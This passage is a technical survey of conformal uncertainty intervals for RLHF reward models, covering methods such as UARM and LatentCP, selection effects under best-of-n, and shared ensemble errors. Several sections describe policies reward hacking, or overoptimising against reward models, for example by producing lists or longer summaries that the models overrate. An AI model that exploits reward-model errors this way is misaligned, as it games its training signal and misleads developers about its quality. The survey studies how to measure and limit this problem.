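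The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to have come in any order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all the scores. The interval contains the new value whenever that rank is k or lower, so

P(new value in interval) ≥ k / (n + 1) ≥ 0.90.

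Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. Without ties, the coverage is at most 0.90 + 1/(n + 1), according to *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025). The argument doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy. A poor model has large errors on the calibration data, which make q large and the intervals wide.

The 90% is marginal coverage, which is an average over both calibration sets and new cases. With a single set of 100 calibration cases, the actual coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 1,000 cases by about 1. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which builds conformal intervals for ratings that language models give, also found that coverage settled at 90% as the calibration set grew.

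The calibration cases must be new to the reward model, because its errors on training data are usually smaller. They must also resemble the cases on which the developer will use the intervals, and they no longer do when a policy changes during training.

### Rescaling an ensemble spread

The interval m ± q has the same width for every response. To make use of an ensemble's disagreement, a tester can divide each error by the ensemble spread s:

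score = |Δ − m| / s,

where Δ is the true reward gap and m the ensemble's mean gap. The k-th smallest score is then a multiplier, and the new interval is m ± q × s. *Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals* (2025) uses this "locally weighted" version because intervals of constant width can cover some subpopulations far too rarely.

With gold reward gaps, q is almost exactly 1.645 times the widening factor from the gold test. The tester doesn't need the t correction for small ensembles, because the calibration errors already reflect the ensemble's size and any errors its members share.

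Conformal intervals can have correct coverage even when the spread isn't useful. The earlier ensemble had three members with a shared error of 0.5 and individual errors of 0.1 (both standard deviations). Its intervals of ±1.64 spreads contained the true gap only about a quarter of the time. With plenty of calibration pairs, conformal prediction raises the multiplier to about 15 and the coverage to 90%. But a spread calculated from three members varies a lot by chance, so these intervals extend 1.3 to each side on average. Intervals of m ± q, which ignore the spread, need to extend only 0.83 for the same coverage. Comparing the average widths of the two versions on new pairs is therefore a quick check of whether the spread contains useful information.

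If no gold gaps are available, a developer can have an annotator rate both responses and use the difference between the ratings in place of Δ. The ensemble's rewards must first be on the rating scale. Dividing by the ensemble spread can then make coverage uneven. Suppose the rating difference has a noise of 1.5, and the ensemble's correct spread is 0.1 on half the pairs and 0.5 on the other half. The total error is 1.50 on the first half and 1.58 on the second, so the intervals should be nearly equal in width. Dividing by the spread makes them five times as wide on the second half, so they cover almost 100% of the rating differences there but only 80% on the first half.

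### Predicting quantiles of the rating

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training the reward model to predict the spread of the ratings directly. Its method, UARM, outputs K + 1 quantiles of the rating at evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1 and uses the median as the reward.

The model learns the quantiles by minimising the pinball loss. For a predicted quantile v at level τ and an observed rating y, the loss is

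τ × (y − v) if y is above v, and (1 − τ) × (v − y) if y is below v.

At τ = 0.9, increasing v by a small amount lowers the loss at a rate of 0.9 when the rating is above v and raises it at a rate of 0.1 when the rating is below. The two effects balance when 10% of ratings are above v, which makes v the 90% quantile.

The predicted quantiles divide the rating scale into K bins, each with an estimated probability of 1/K. For every number of bins j, UARM finds the shortest stretch of j consecutive bins. A calibration rating's score is the smallest j whose stretch contains the rating. The k-th smallest score sets the number of bins in every new interval. With K = 20, that number would be about 18 if the quantiles were perfect and higher if they were overconfident. The interval is narrow for responses whose predicted quantiles are close together.

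The construction closely resembles the conformal histogram regression of Sesia and Romano, who require each interval to contain all the shorter ones. UARM has no such requirement, so its guarantee has a gap. Suppose the predicted quantiles for a response are 0, 1, 6, 8 and 10. The shortest single bin runs from 0 to 1, but the shortest pair of neighbouring bins runs from 6 to 10. A rating of 0.5 lies in the shortest single bin, so its score is 1. If calibration selects two bins, this rating counts as covered in the proof, although the interval from 6 to 10 doesn't contain it.

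Pan and colleagues state their marginal coverage theorem for exchangeable data, but the proof also relies on the intervals being nested. They get nesting by assuming the rating distribution has a single peak, an assumption they apply only to conditional coverage. Ratings can have two peaks when annotators disagree strongly, and learned quantiles can imply two peaks even when the ratings have one. UARM's intervals also can't extend beyond the lowest and highest predicted quantiles. If more than 10% of ratings fall outside that range, no number of bins gives 90% coverage. Sesia and Romano's bins, by contrast, span all possible values.

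The conditional coverage theorem guarantees that, with enough data, coverage is close to 90% or higher for nearly every individual response. It assumes independent draws, a distribution with a single peak, and learned quantiles that converge to the true ones. The result depends mostly on the last assumption, because a model with the true quantiles would have correct conditional coverage without any calibration.

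### Rating noise treated as doubt about the reward

Pan and colleagues say these intervals target the ground-truth reward, but calibrate them on observed ratings. The intervals' width therefore reflects both noise in the annotators' ratings and uncertainty about the reward.

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the policy generates a group of responses to one prompt. The developer subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. UARM treats the interval width as measurement noise in the reward. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards and gives less weight to responses with wide intervals.

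Suppose the model has learned every response's average rating exactly, the rewards in a group have a variance of 1, and individual ratings scatter around their averages with a variance of 1. UARM subtracts the second variance from the first, which leaves an estimate of almost no real differences within the group, so the policy learns almost nothing from rewards that are all correct. The published conversion makes this worse because it divides the full width of the interval by 1.645 to get a standard deviation. A normal 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the noise variance comes out four times too large.

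The experiments used three data sets, with 20% of each training set held out for calibration. The researchers ranked the test responses by estimated uncertainty, kept the most certain half and measured the error of the predicted ratings there. This table gives the mean squared error:

| Data set | Rating | Random half | Ensemble | Best other method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness | 0.611 | 0.433 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
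| UltraFeedback | Overall score | 1.481 | 0.473 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm | 0.173 | 0.110 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

UARM also had the lowest mean absolute error and the highest R² (the share of variance explained) on all three. But all three measures, like a rank correlation, use uncertainty only to rank responses, so they don't show whether the widths are the right size. The results include no coverage rates or average widths, so they don't test the 90% intervals even for ratings. A method can also do well by predicting ratings more accurately or by identifying which of its predictions are accurate, and the results don't separate the two. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

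### Intervals for model judges

Researchers have also measured coverage directly for ratings given by language models acting as judges. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* compared nine conformal methods on summarisation and reasoning tasks, using the probabilities a judge assigns to each possible rating. Because ratings are whole numbers, the researchers moved the ends of each interval to values on the rating scale, which improved coverage. For example, moving an interval's upper end from 3.9 to 4 makes it include a rating of 4. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) applies split conformal prediction to panels of several judges.

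Conformal intervals can have correct coverage and still be too wide to give much information about a score, as results for models that judge images and text show. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) compared eight conformal methods at a nominal level of 90%. The best had 90.0% coverage with an average width of 3.05 points. If the ratings run from 1 to 5, as is common for such judges, that is about three-quarters of the scale. Some of the other methods covered far more than 90%, with intervals so wide that the paper calls them uninformative.

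For process reward models, *Know What You Don't Know* gives a one-sided guarantee. It calibrates a predicted low quantile of the success rate by subtracting a margin, so that the observed rate is above the resulting lower bound at least as often as claimed. If the predicted quantile is 0.50 and the margin is 0.10, the lower bound is 0.40. Like the paper's 80% intervals, this bound applies to the success rate observed in the next eight rollouts.

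### From preference labels to the reward gap

*Beyond Prediction* (Zheng, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) introduces LatentCP, a method that covers a latent quantity without observing it. The method needs a formula for the probability of each observation given the latent value, but no prior for the latent values. For preferences, the Bradley–Terry model supplies this formula. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to reward gaps.

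The developer chooses two miss rates, one for the reward gap and a smaller one for the labels. With 0.10 for the gap and 0.02 for the labels, the steps are:

1. Train a reward model on some of the comparisons. Score each calibration label by −ln of the probability that the model gave it.
2. Use split conformal prediction with a miss rate of 0.02 to find the threshold q. For a new pair, form a label set from every label whose score is at most q.
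3. Keep every reward gap for which the Bradley–Terry formula gives the label set a probability of at least 1 − 0.02/0.10, or 80%.

If the label set contains only "A", the condition is σ(Δ) ≥ 0.80, so Δ must be at least ln 4, or about 1.39. If it contains only "B", Δ must be at most −1.39. If it contains both labels, their probabilities sum to 100% for any Δ, so the interval is the whole number line. Liu, Xu and colleagues also use the whole line when the label set is empty.

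The intervals contain the true gap at least 90% of the time, which follows from Markov's inequality. For each pair, let M be the probability, given the true gap, that the next label falls outside the label set. The label sets miss at most 2% of labels, so M averages at most 0.02. The method excludes the true gap only when M is above 0.20. Because M is never negative and averages at most 0.02, it can exceed 0.20 in at most 10% of cases.

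Zheng and colleagues tested LatentCP on eight simulated problems with known latent values, and it reached the nominal 90% coverage on all of them. Methods that estimated a prior, or replaced each latent value with a single estimate from its observation, often fell short. LatentCP's sets were larger than those from ordinary conformal prediction with access to the true latent values, because LatentCP calibrates without them.

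### Why so many intervals are the whole line

For pairs, LatentCP can output only three intervals: at least 1.39, at most −1.39, or all values. The limit of 1.39 depends only on the two miss rates. Two pairs with predicted preferences of 97% and 99.9% can get the same interval, and the ensemble spread affects the interval only if it changes the label scores.

When labels are noisy, the interval is often the whole line. For example, if annotators prefer A 70% of the time in every pair, every label set has to contain both labels, so every interval is the whole line even if the reward model estimates every gap exactly.

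The result is only slightly better when some pairs are more one-sided. If the true gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.4, as in the gold test, even a perfect reward model gets a one-label set for only about 22% of pairs, all with gaps beyond ±1.73. The interval for the other 78% is the whole line. Coverage is 100% at a nominal level of 90%, because every one-label set gives an interval that contains the true gap.

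A higher label miss rate produces more one-label sets, but each set then says less about the gap. With the overall miss rate fixed at 0.10, the interval for a set with only "A" changes as follows:

| Label miss rate | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | at least 2.20 |
| 0.02 | at least 1.39 |
| 0.05 | at least 0 |
| 0.08 | at least −1.39 |

At 0.08, the interval doesn't even show which response is better. Zheng and colleagues recommend choosing the label miss rate that gives the smallest average set size on separate data. This works when sets are finite, but every interval in the table is infinitely long.

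Liu, Xu and colleagues use the sets to train a policy with a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. Their variant trains against the worst gap in each set. With the miss rates above, it aims for an 80% preference when the set has one label and a 50% preference when the interval is the whole line. This caution helped when they flipped 20% of the training labels on HelpSteer2. Between the fourth and eighth passes through the data, ordinary DPO's log loss on clean test labels rose from 0.68 to 0.73, while their method's stayed at 0.68. They also prove that the caution can leave a bias in the policy that remains however many unlabelled prompts they add.

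### When the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong

LatentCP's guarantee depends on the formula that links gaps to labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues prove that if the formula is wrong by D on average, the probability of missing the true gap is at most

0.10 × (1 + D/0.02).

D is the total variation distance between the true and assumed label distributions. With two labels, this is the difference in the probability that A wins. An average error of one percentage point in that probability raises the limit from 0.10 to 0.15. D is divided by the label miss rate, so a smaller miss rate makes the bound more sensitive to D.

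For a single pair, some gap always matches the true preference probability, so D is zero if the tester defines the true gap that way. Errors arise when one reward function has to fit many pairs. In the earlier example with three 70% preferences that no reward function fits exactly, the best-fitting rewards give 64%, 64% and 76%. The average error is 6 points, which raises the upper bound on the miss rate to 0.40, though the actual rate may be much lower.

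### What the LatentCP-DPO experiments measured

Liu, Xu and colleagues measured coverage in an experiment where the true rewards were known. They took real prompts from Nectar, a data set of ranked responses, assigned artificial rewards to six responses per prompt, and drew rankings from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. The allowed miss rates were 30% for rewards and 10% for rankings. The ranking sets contained 90.2% of rankings, almost exactly the 90% target. The reward sets contained the true rewards 97.5% of the time, far above the guaranteed 70%. The guarantee relies on Markov's inequality, which holds for any distribution of M but gave a very loose bound here.

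They then broke the Plackett–Luce assumption slightly, for instance by swapping two neighbouring responses in 10% of rankings. Coverage of the rewards rose to 98.0%, probably because the ranking sets also grew, from 53 to 57 of the 720 possible rankings. A large safety margin can keep coverage high despite small errors in the formula, even though the worst-case bound gets weaker.

The experiments with language models and real preferences measured coverage of rankings and labels, not of latent rewards. On Nectar, the researchers calibrated ranking sets separately for each trained policy, so coverage would be close to the nominal level even for a poor policy. Set size is therefore the more useful comparison. At a nominal level of about 90%, the sets contained an average of 437 of the 720 possible rankings with LatentCP-DPO and 448 with ordinary DPO. The sets used to train the policy also often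 excluded little. With a miss rate of 0.01 for rankings, only 0.15% of prompts had a pair of responses that appeared in the same order in every ranking in the set. With a miss rate of 0.28, 28% of prompts did.

On HelpSteer2, the label sets had 89.0% coverage at a nominal 90%. They contained 1.66 labels on average, so about two-thirds of pairs got both labels. All the misses came from the remaining third, where the set excluded the annotators' choice about 33% of the time. Overall coverage was close to 90% mainly because most sets contained both labels and so couldn't be wrong.

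### Finite intervals from repeated labels

Neither UARM nor LatentCP relies on an ensemble's spread. UARM produces finite intervals, but they cover ratings rather than the reward gap. LatentCP does cover the reward gap, but with one label per pair it can never bound the gap on both sides.

Collecting several labels per pair would ease this trade-off, because LatentCP works with any observation whose probability depends on the reward gap in a known way. A developer could use the number of independent annotators who vote for A. Suppose annotators are evenly split on every pair and the reward model correctly predicts this. With 20 votes per pair, the 98% set runs from 5 to 15 votes for A. The method then keeps every preference probability that gives this range at least an 80% chance. These probabilities run from 31% to 69%, which corresponds to reward gaps from −0.78 to 0.78. With one vote per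 pair, the same model's interval includes every possible reward gap. However, few human data sets have 20 votes per pair.

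## Coverage when a policy is optimised against the reward model

Developers test intervals on held-out pairs but use them on responses that the reward model scores highly, where coverage can be much lower. One cause is selection, because the highest-scoring of many responses is often one that the reward model overrates. The other cause is distribution shift, because training moves the policy towards responses unlike those the reward model learned from. The reward model's errors may be larger on these responses, and all members of an ensemble may make the same error.

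### Picking the highest score

Suppose a policy generates 16 equally good responses to a prompt, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and standard normal. (Each reward is measured relative to a fixed reference response, so it has a definite value.) Each 90% interval extends 1.645 to either side of the estimate, and for a response picked at random it contains the true reward 90% of the time. Best-of-16 sampling keeps the response with the highest estimated reward, which is the one with the largest error because all 16 are equally good. That response's interval contains the true reward only if all 16 errors are below 1.645, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁶, or 44%.

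| Responses | Coverage for the top-scoring one | Its average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 44% | 1.77 |
| 64 | 4% | 2.34 |

The average error grows slowly with n and never exceeds √(2 ln n), a classical limit that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to compare best-of-n sampling with more cautious selection. Coverage still falls sharply because the width of the interval stays the same. It falls less if the errors are correlated. If half the error variance were common to all 16 responses, coverage would be 69%.

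Accepting a candidate only when its measured score passes a threshold can have the same effect, even with a single candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by 1 unit, measured with a standard normal error. The error averages zero over all measurements, but 1.53 over those that show an improvement, where the change is accepted.

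Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, study this problem for decisions in general. They point out that 90% coverage for each action doesn't imply 90% coverage for the chosen action. They consider a decision-maker who picks the action whose prediction set has the best worst case. For a reward model, that means picking the response with the highest lower bound on reward. They define policy-coupled coverage, which requires the chosen action's set to contain its outcome at the stated rate under this rule.

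The tester also has to decide which true reward the interval should contain. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, measures coverage separately for the true value of the selected option and for the value of the option that is truly best. A developer who wants to know how good the chosen response is needs coverage of the selected option's value.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can reply that selection doesn't change coverage if the intervals come from the correct posterior. Let D be all the data, including the 16 estimates. Given D, each response's 90% credible interval contains its true reward with probability 0.90. If the selection rule depends only on D, the selected response is fixed once D is known, so its interval also has probability 0.90 of containing its true reward. Averaging over D leaves this probability at 0.90, regardless of the number of candidates.

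For a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ², and an estimate x whose error has variance σ², the posterior has

mean = x × τ² / (τ² + σ²), variance = τ²σ² / (τ² + σ²).

With both variances equal to 1, as in the earlier examples, the posterior mean is half the estimate. The highest of 16 estimates averages 2.50, but the true reward of that response averages 1.25. For an estimate of 2.50, the credible interval is centred on 1.25 and runs from 0.09 to 2.41. The uncorrected interval runs from 0.86 to 4.14. Uncorrected intervals contain the true reward of the highest-scoring response 69% of the time.

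This works only if the prior matches how much the true rewards vary between responses to the same prompt. In the table, the error variance is 1 throughout, and a flat prior means that the estimate isn't shrunk at all:

| Standard deviation of true rewards | Standard deviation of prior | Coverage, random response | Coverage, top of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 0 | 1 | 98% | 85% |
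| 2 | 1 | 70% | 49% |
| 1 | flat | 90% | 69% |
| 0 | flat | 90% | 44% |

In the third row the prior is too narrow, so the intervals shrink too far and usually fall below the top response's true reward. The last two rows are more worrying for a tester because the intervals pass a test on random responses but fail on selected ones.

The prior must also have the right shape in its upper tail, because the selected responses come from there. And it must describe the responses that the current policy generates, which change during training. The Laplace method's prior on the weights is not guaranteed to imply the right variation between responses, and the Bayesian argument does not apply to a plain ensemble, which has no explicit prior.

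The argument also fails if the selection uses information that the posterior leaves out, such as the score of a second reward model. It fails too if the posterior treats shared errors as independent, even if the prior for the rewards is correct.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so the reward model has to score responses that were rare or absent in its training data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the resulting error in the average reward using the reward model's error on its training distribution and a coefficient that grows as the policy moves away from that distribution. A test on held-out pairs measures the error on the training distribution but not the coefficient.

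Eisenstein and colleagues show how little such a test can reveal. On held-out Reddit summaries, the accuracies of their 25 reward models of each size were almost identical, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. The researchers then let each model choose the best of 64 summaries and asked the others to score its choice. This table gives the gain in average reward over a single random summary:

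| Reward model size | According to the model that chose | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| 770 million | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| 3 billion | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

Reward models with a different pretraining seed from the model that chose the responses showed only 74–80% of the gain it had estimated. Models with the same pretraining seed shared more than half of this overestimate, so an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed will have too small a spread on selected responses. Even the figures in the last column may be too high, since all 25 models were trained on the same preference labels and similar pretraining text.

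Ensembles with different pretraining seeds produced better policies but did not prevent overoptimisation. When the largest reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, a larger judge model preferred the chosen summary to the starting policy's 90.0% of the time for these ensembles, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining seed and 85.3% for single models. With the smallest reward models, weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced the judge's average score from −0.34 to −0.82 for ensembles with different pretraining seeds, and from −0.46 to −1.78 for single models.

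Eisenstein and colleagues found that after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses in the assistant task were lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, whereas policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Policies trained on individual ensemble members mostly changed in the same ways, so averaging the members did not remove the incentive for these changes.

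Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so their frequency gave the reward models no basis for scoring them higher. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives the variance of the ensemble mean's error. For J members whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, it is

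σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

With five members and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean's error is 0.6σ², more than the 0.5σ² that two independent members would give. A higher correlation increases this error but reduces the spread, because the expected squared disagreement between members is proportional to 1 − ρ. The paper also proves that, apart from any constant offset for the prompt, the mean overstates the best of K responses by at most √(2v ln K) in expectation, where v measures the size of the mean's error. Adding members reduces only the part of v that comes from errors they don't share.

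### How the spread changes during training

Researchers measure how far a policy has moved by its KL distance from the starting policy. To compute it, they divide each response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting policy, take the logarithm, and average over the new policy's responses. As this distance grows, the spread must grow as fast as the reward model's errors for the intervals to keep their coverage.

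Zhai and colleagues plotted average spread against KL distance for their two adapter ensembles. The plain ensemble's spread rose quickly between 0 and 50, which made it hard to tell good responses from those of overoptimised policies, which were at distances of roughly 50 to 100. The diverse ensemble's spread rose more gradually, which Zhai and colleagues interpret as better detection of unfamiliar responses. A gradual rise helps to tell early responses from late ones, but it would give correct coverage only if the errors also rose gradually, and the plot does not show the errors.

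Coste and colleagues measured the ensemble variance while training a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). When the policy maximised the ensemble's mean reward, the variance almost tripled without label noise and grew about 2.5-fold with 25% noise. Subtracting a tenth of the variance from the reward limited the growth to about 20% in the noisy case. If the variance triples, the standard deviation grows about 1.7-fold, so coverage would hold only if the typical error grew no more than 1.7-fold.

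### Whether a better gold score is evidence of coverage

Coste and colleagues mainly report the quality of the final responses. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of their reward models had 44 million. They compared a single reward model with three ways of using an ensemble of five: taking the mean reward, the lowest reward, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts. All three ensemble methods improved the final gold score over single models, by up to about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. With noise, optimising the ensemble mean eventually led to overoptimisation, while the two more cautious methods avoided it. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably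 reduced performance.

This is good evidence that ensembles help, but weak evidence that their intervals have correct coverage. Much of the gain doesn't depend on the spread, because the mean doesn't use it and still did better than a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues also found little difference between methods. With the largest models and different pretraining seeds, the win rate on summaries was 90.0% for the mean, 89.5% for the mean minus the standard deviation, and 88.3% for the lowest reward.

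Second, a penalty can work with intervals of the wrong width. Take two responses:

| | Mean reward | Ensemble spread | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3.0 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Response B | 2.0 | 0.05 | 1.8 |

Subtracting ten times the spread gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 1.5, so the developer correctly picks B. This works because A has the larger spread and the developer chose a large enough multiplier. But the claimed 95% lower bounds, 1.645 spreads below the mean, are 2.67 for A and 1.92 for B, and each response's true reward is below its bound. If the developer instead discards the more uncertain half of the responses and keeps the best of the rest, only the order of the spreads matters, not their sizes. A claim that the reward is at least 2.67 with 95% probability is correct only if the spread has the right width, and tuning for performance does not ensure that.

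Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable penalty weights worked well. Doubling the weight has the same effect as doubling every variance, so their final gold scores would have been similar if all the variances had been wrong by a factor of two. Those scores therefore can't show that the variances were the right size.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three ensemble methods from one formula. If R is the uncertain reward of a response, the cautious reward is

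−β ln E[ e^(−R/β) ].

For large β this approaches the mean reward, and for small β the lowest possible reward. If R is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, it equals m − s²/(2β). Hahami and colleagues set β to the strength of the KL penalty, which leaves no separate weight to tune. They note that a freely tuned weight may compensate for errors in the variance, so calibration becomes essential when the weight is fixed. With β = 0.1 and a correct s of 0.5, the penalty s²/(2β) is 1.25. If the ensemble spread is half the correct size, the penalty falls to 0.31. They add that a variance computed from five ensemble members has a typical relative error of 71% even without any bias.

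Using the lowest member's reward also involves a claim about coverage. Coste and colleagues reason that it prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the true reward. In the ideal case where the true reward behaves like a sixth member, this condition holds for five in six randomly chosen responses. It fails whenever all five members overestimate the true reward, as with the lists.

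### Testing on the policy's own responses

A search for measurements from 2025 and 2026 turned up no study that counted how often a reward model's intervals contained the gold reward as a policy moved away from its starting point. A tester with a gold reward model could make the measurement by extending the basic gold test:

1. Train a policy against the ensemble and save copies at several KL distances, such as 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50.
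2. For each copy, take fresh prompts and generate 16 responses from the policy and one reference response from the starting policy.
3. Compute the interval for the gap between each response and the reference. Measure coverage for a response picked at random, and separately for the one with the highest score.
4. Count misses above and below the interval separately. An accurate 90% interval has about 5% of each, while optimisation should mostly produce true gaps below the interval.
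5. Repeat the measurement on the same responses with a second ensemble, trained on fresh labels, that played no part in training or selection.

The difference in coverage between the random and the top-scoring response shows the effect of selection at that distance. But training also selects, because it reinforces responses that the first ensemble overrates. The second ensemble helps to separate the effect of this selection from that of unfamiliar responses. Suppose coverage for random responses falls from 90% to 60% with the first ensemble and to 75% with the second. About half of the first ensemble's loss then comes from errors specific to it, and the other half also occurs with the second ensemble, which the policy was not trained against.

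As in the basic test, each training run counts as one observation. Coste and colleagues repeated their main PPO experiments with three policy seeds, but a coverage test also needs newly trained ensembles.

The choice of gold model matters more here than on held-out pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges: a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and a prompted language model not trained on those data. They found more overoptimisation with the prompted model. A gold model that shares training data with the ensemble is therefore likely to make coverage look too good at large KL distances.

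If the tester has only noisy measures of quality, the noise looks like an error shared by all ensemble members. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* removes it by using two measures with independent errors, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge. The ensemble's error against one measure, multiplied by its error against the other, equals its true squared error on average. Collecting two labels per comparison allows a similar correction.

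### Reweighting the calibration data

Pan and colleagues calibrate UARM's conformal intervals on data from the reward model's training distribution, so the guarantee does not extend to the responses of a policy in training. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) extends conformal prediction to a known change in the inputs. For a reward interval, the steps are:

1. Compute each calibration response's error, as in split conformal prediction.
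2. Give it a weight w, equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the calibration data.
3. Give the new response its own weight, and treat its unknown error as infinite.
4. Divide all the weights by their total. The interval's half-width is the smallest error at which the cumulative weight reaches 90%.

If the new policy favours responses with large errors, those errors get more weight and the interval widens. The coverage guarantee requires that the true reward of a given response, or its distribution, stay the same when the policy changes. A fixed gold model meets this condition.

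Under best-of-n sampling, a response that scores higher than a share F of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt has weight n × F^(n−1). With n = 16, the maximum weight is 16, and a median response has a weight of only 0.0005. A thousand calibration responses are then worth about 120 equally weighted ones, or about 31 with n = 64. A developer who can collect new data can more easily apply best-of-n to every calibration prompt, obtain the true value for the selected response only, and use ordinary conformal prediction. This works because the calibration and new cases have gone through the same selection.

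Reinforcement learning produces far larger weights. At a KL distance of 10, a typical response from the new policy has a weight of about e¹⁰, or 22,000. If the new response accounts for more than 10% of the total weight, the interval is the whole number line. Calibration weights average 1, so avoiding this takes about 200,000 responses from the starting policy, and a few rare ones would still largely determine the result. At a distance of 50, the typical weight is about 5 × 10²¹. If the new policy writes something the starting policy never would, no calibration response can represent it. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026), which applies the method to models that predict the effects of actions, lists this as a limitation. It also shows that errors in the weights can reduce coverage by up to the total variation distance between the weighted calibration data and the real target.

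*Range-GRPO* (2026) makes the weights manageable by reducing each response to a "judgment state" with few possible values. It weights calibration cases by how common their state is among the current policy's responses, and assumes that the reference reward has about the same distribution within a state before and after the shift. Reward hacking can violate this assumption, because a policy may learn to produce responses that fall into a good state but are worse than the earlier responses in that state.

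The weights also assume that the new policy doesn't depend on the calibration data. This holds if the developer trains the policy using only the reward model, but not if the developer uses the calibrated intervals as penalties or to decide when to stop training. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes this second case, called feedback covariate shift, from ordinary covariate shift and extends the guarantee to it. Repeated updates add further dependence, and *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that plain probability ratios do not capture it.

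Even these extensions cover only a policy that is already fixed. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that using the resulting sets to choose a policy invalidates their coverage again. Its method limits the policy instead of widening the intervals. It starts from a safe policy with known results and uses calibration data to cap how much more likely the new policy may make any response than the safe policy does. It then rejects some of the new policy's samples to enforce the cap. Raising the cap moves the result from nearly the safe policy to nearly the optimised one.

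The method controls the average of any bounded loss under certain stability conditions. A developer could therefore count each missed interval as a loss of 1 and aim for an average of at most 0.10. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules, but not on reward intervals. For a heavily optimised policy, the cap might have to be so low that it undoes most of the optimisation.
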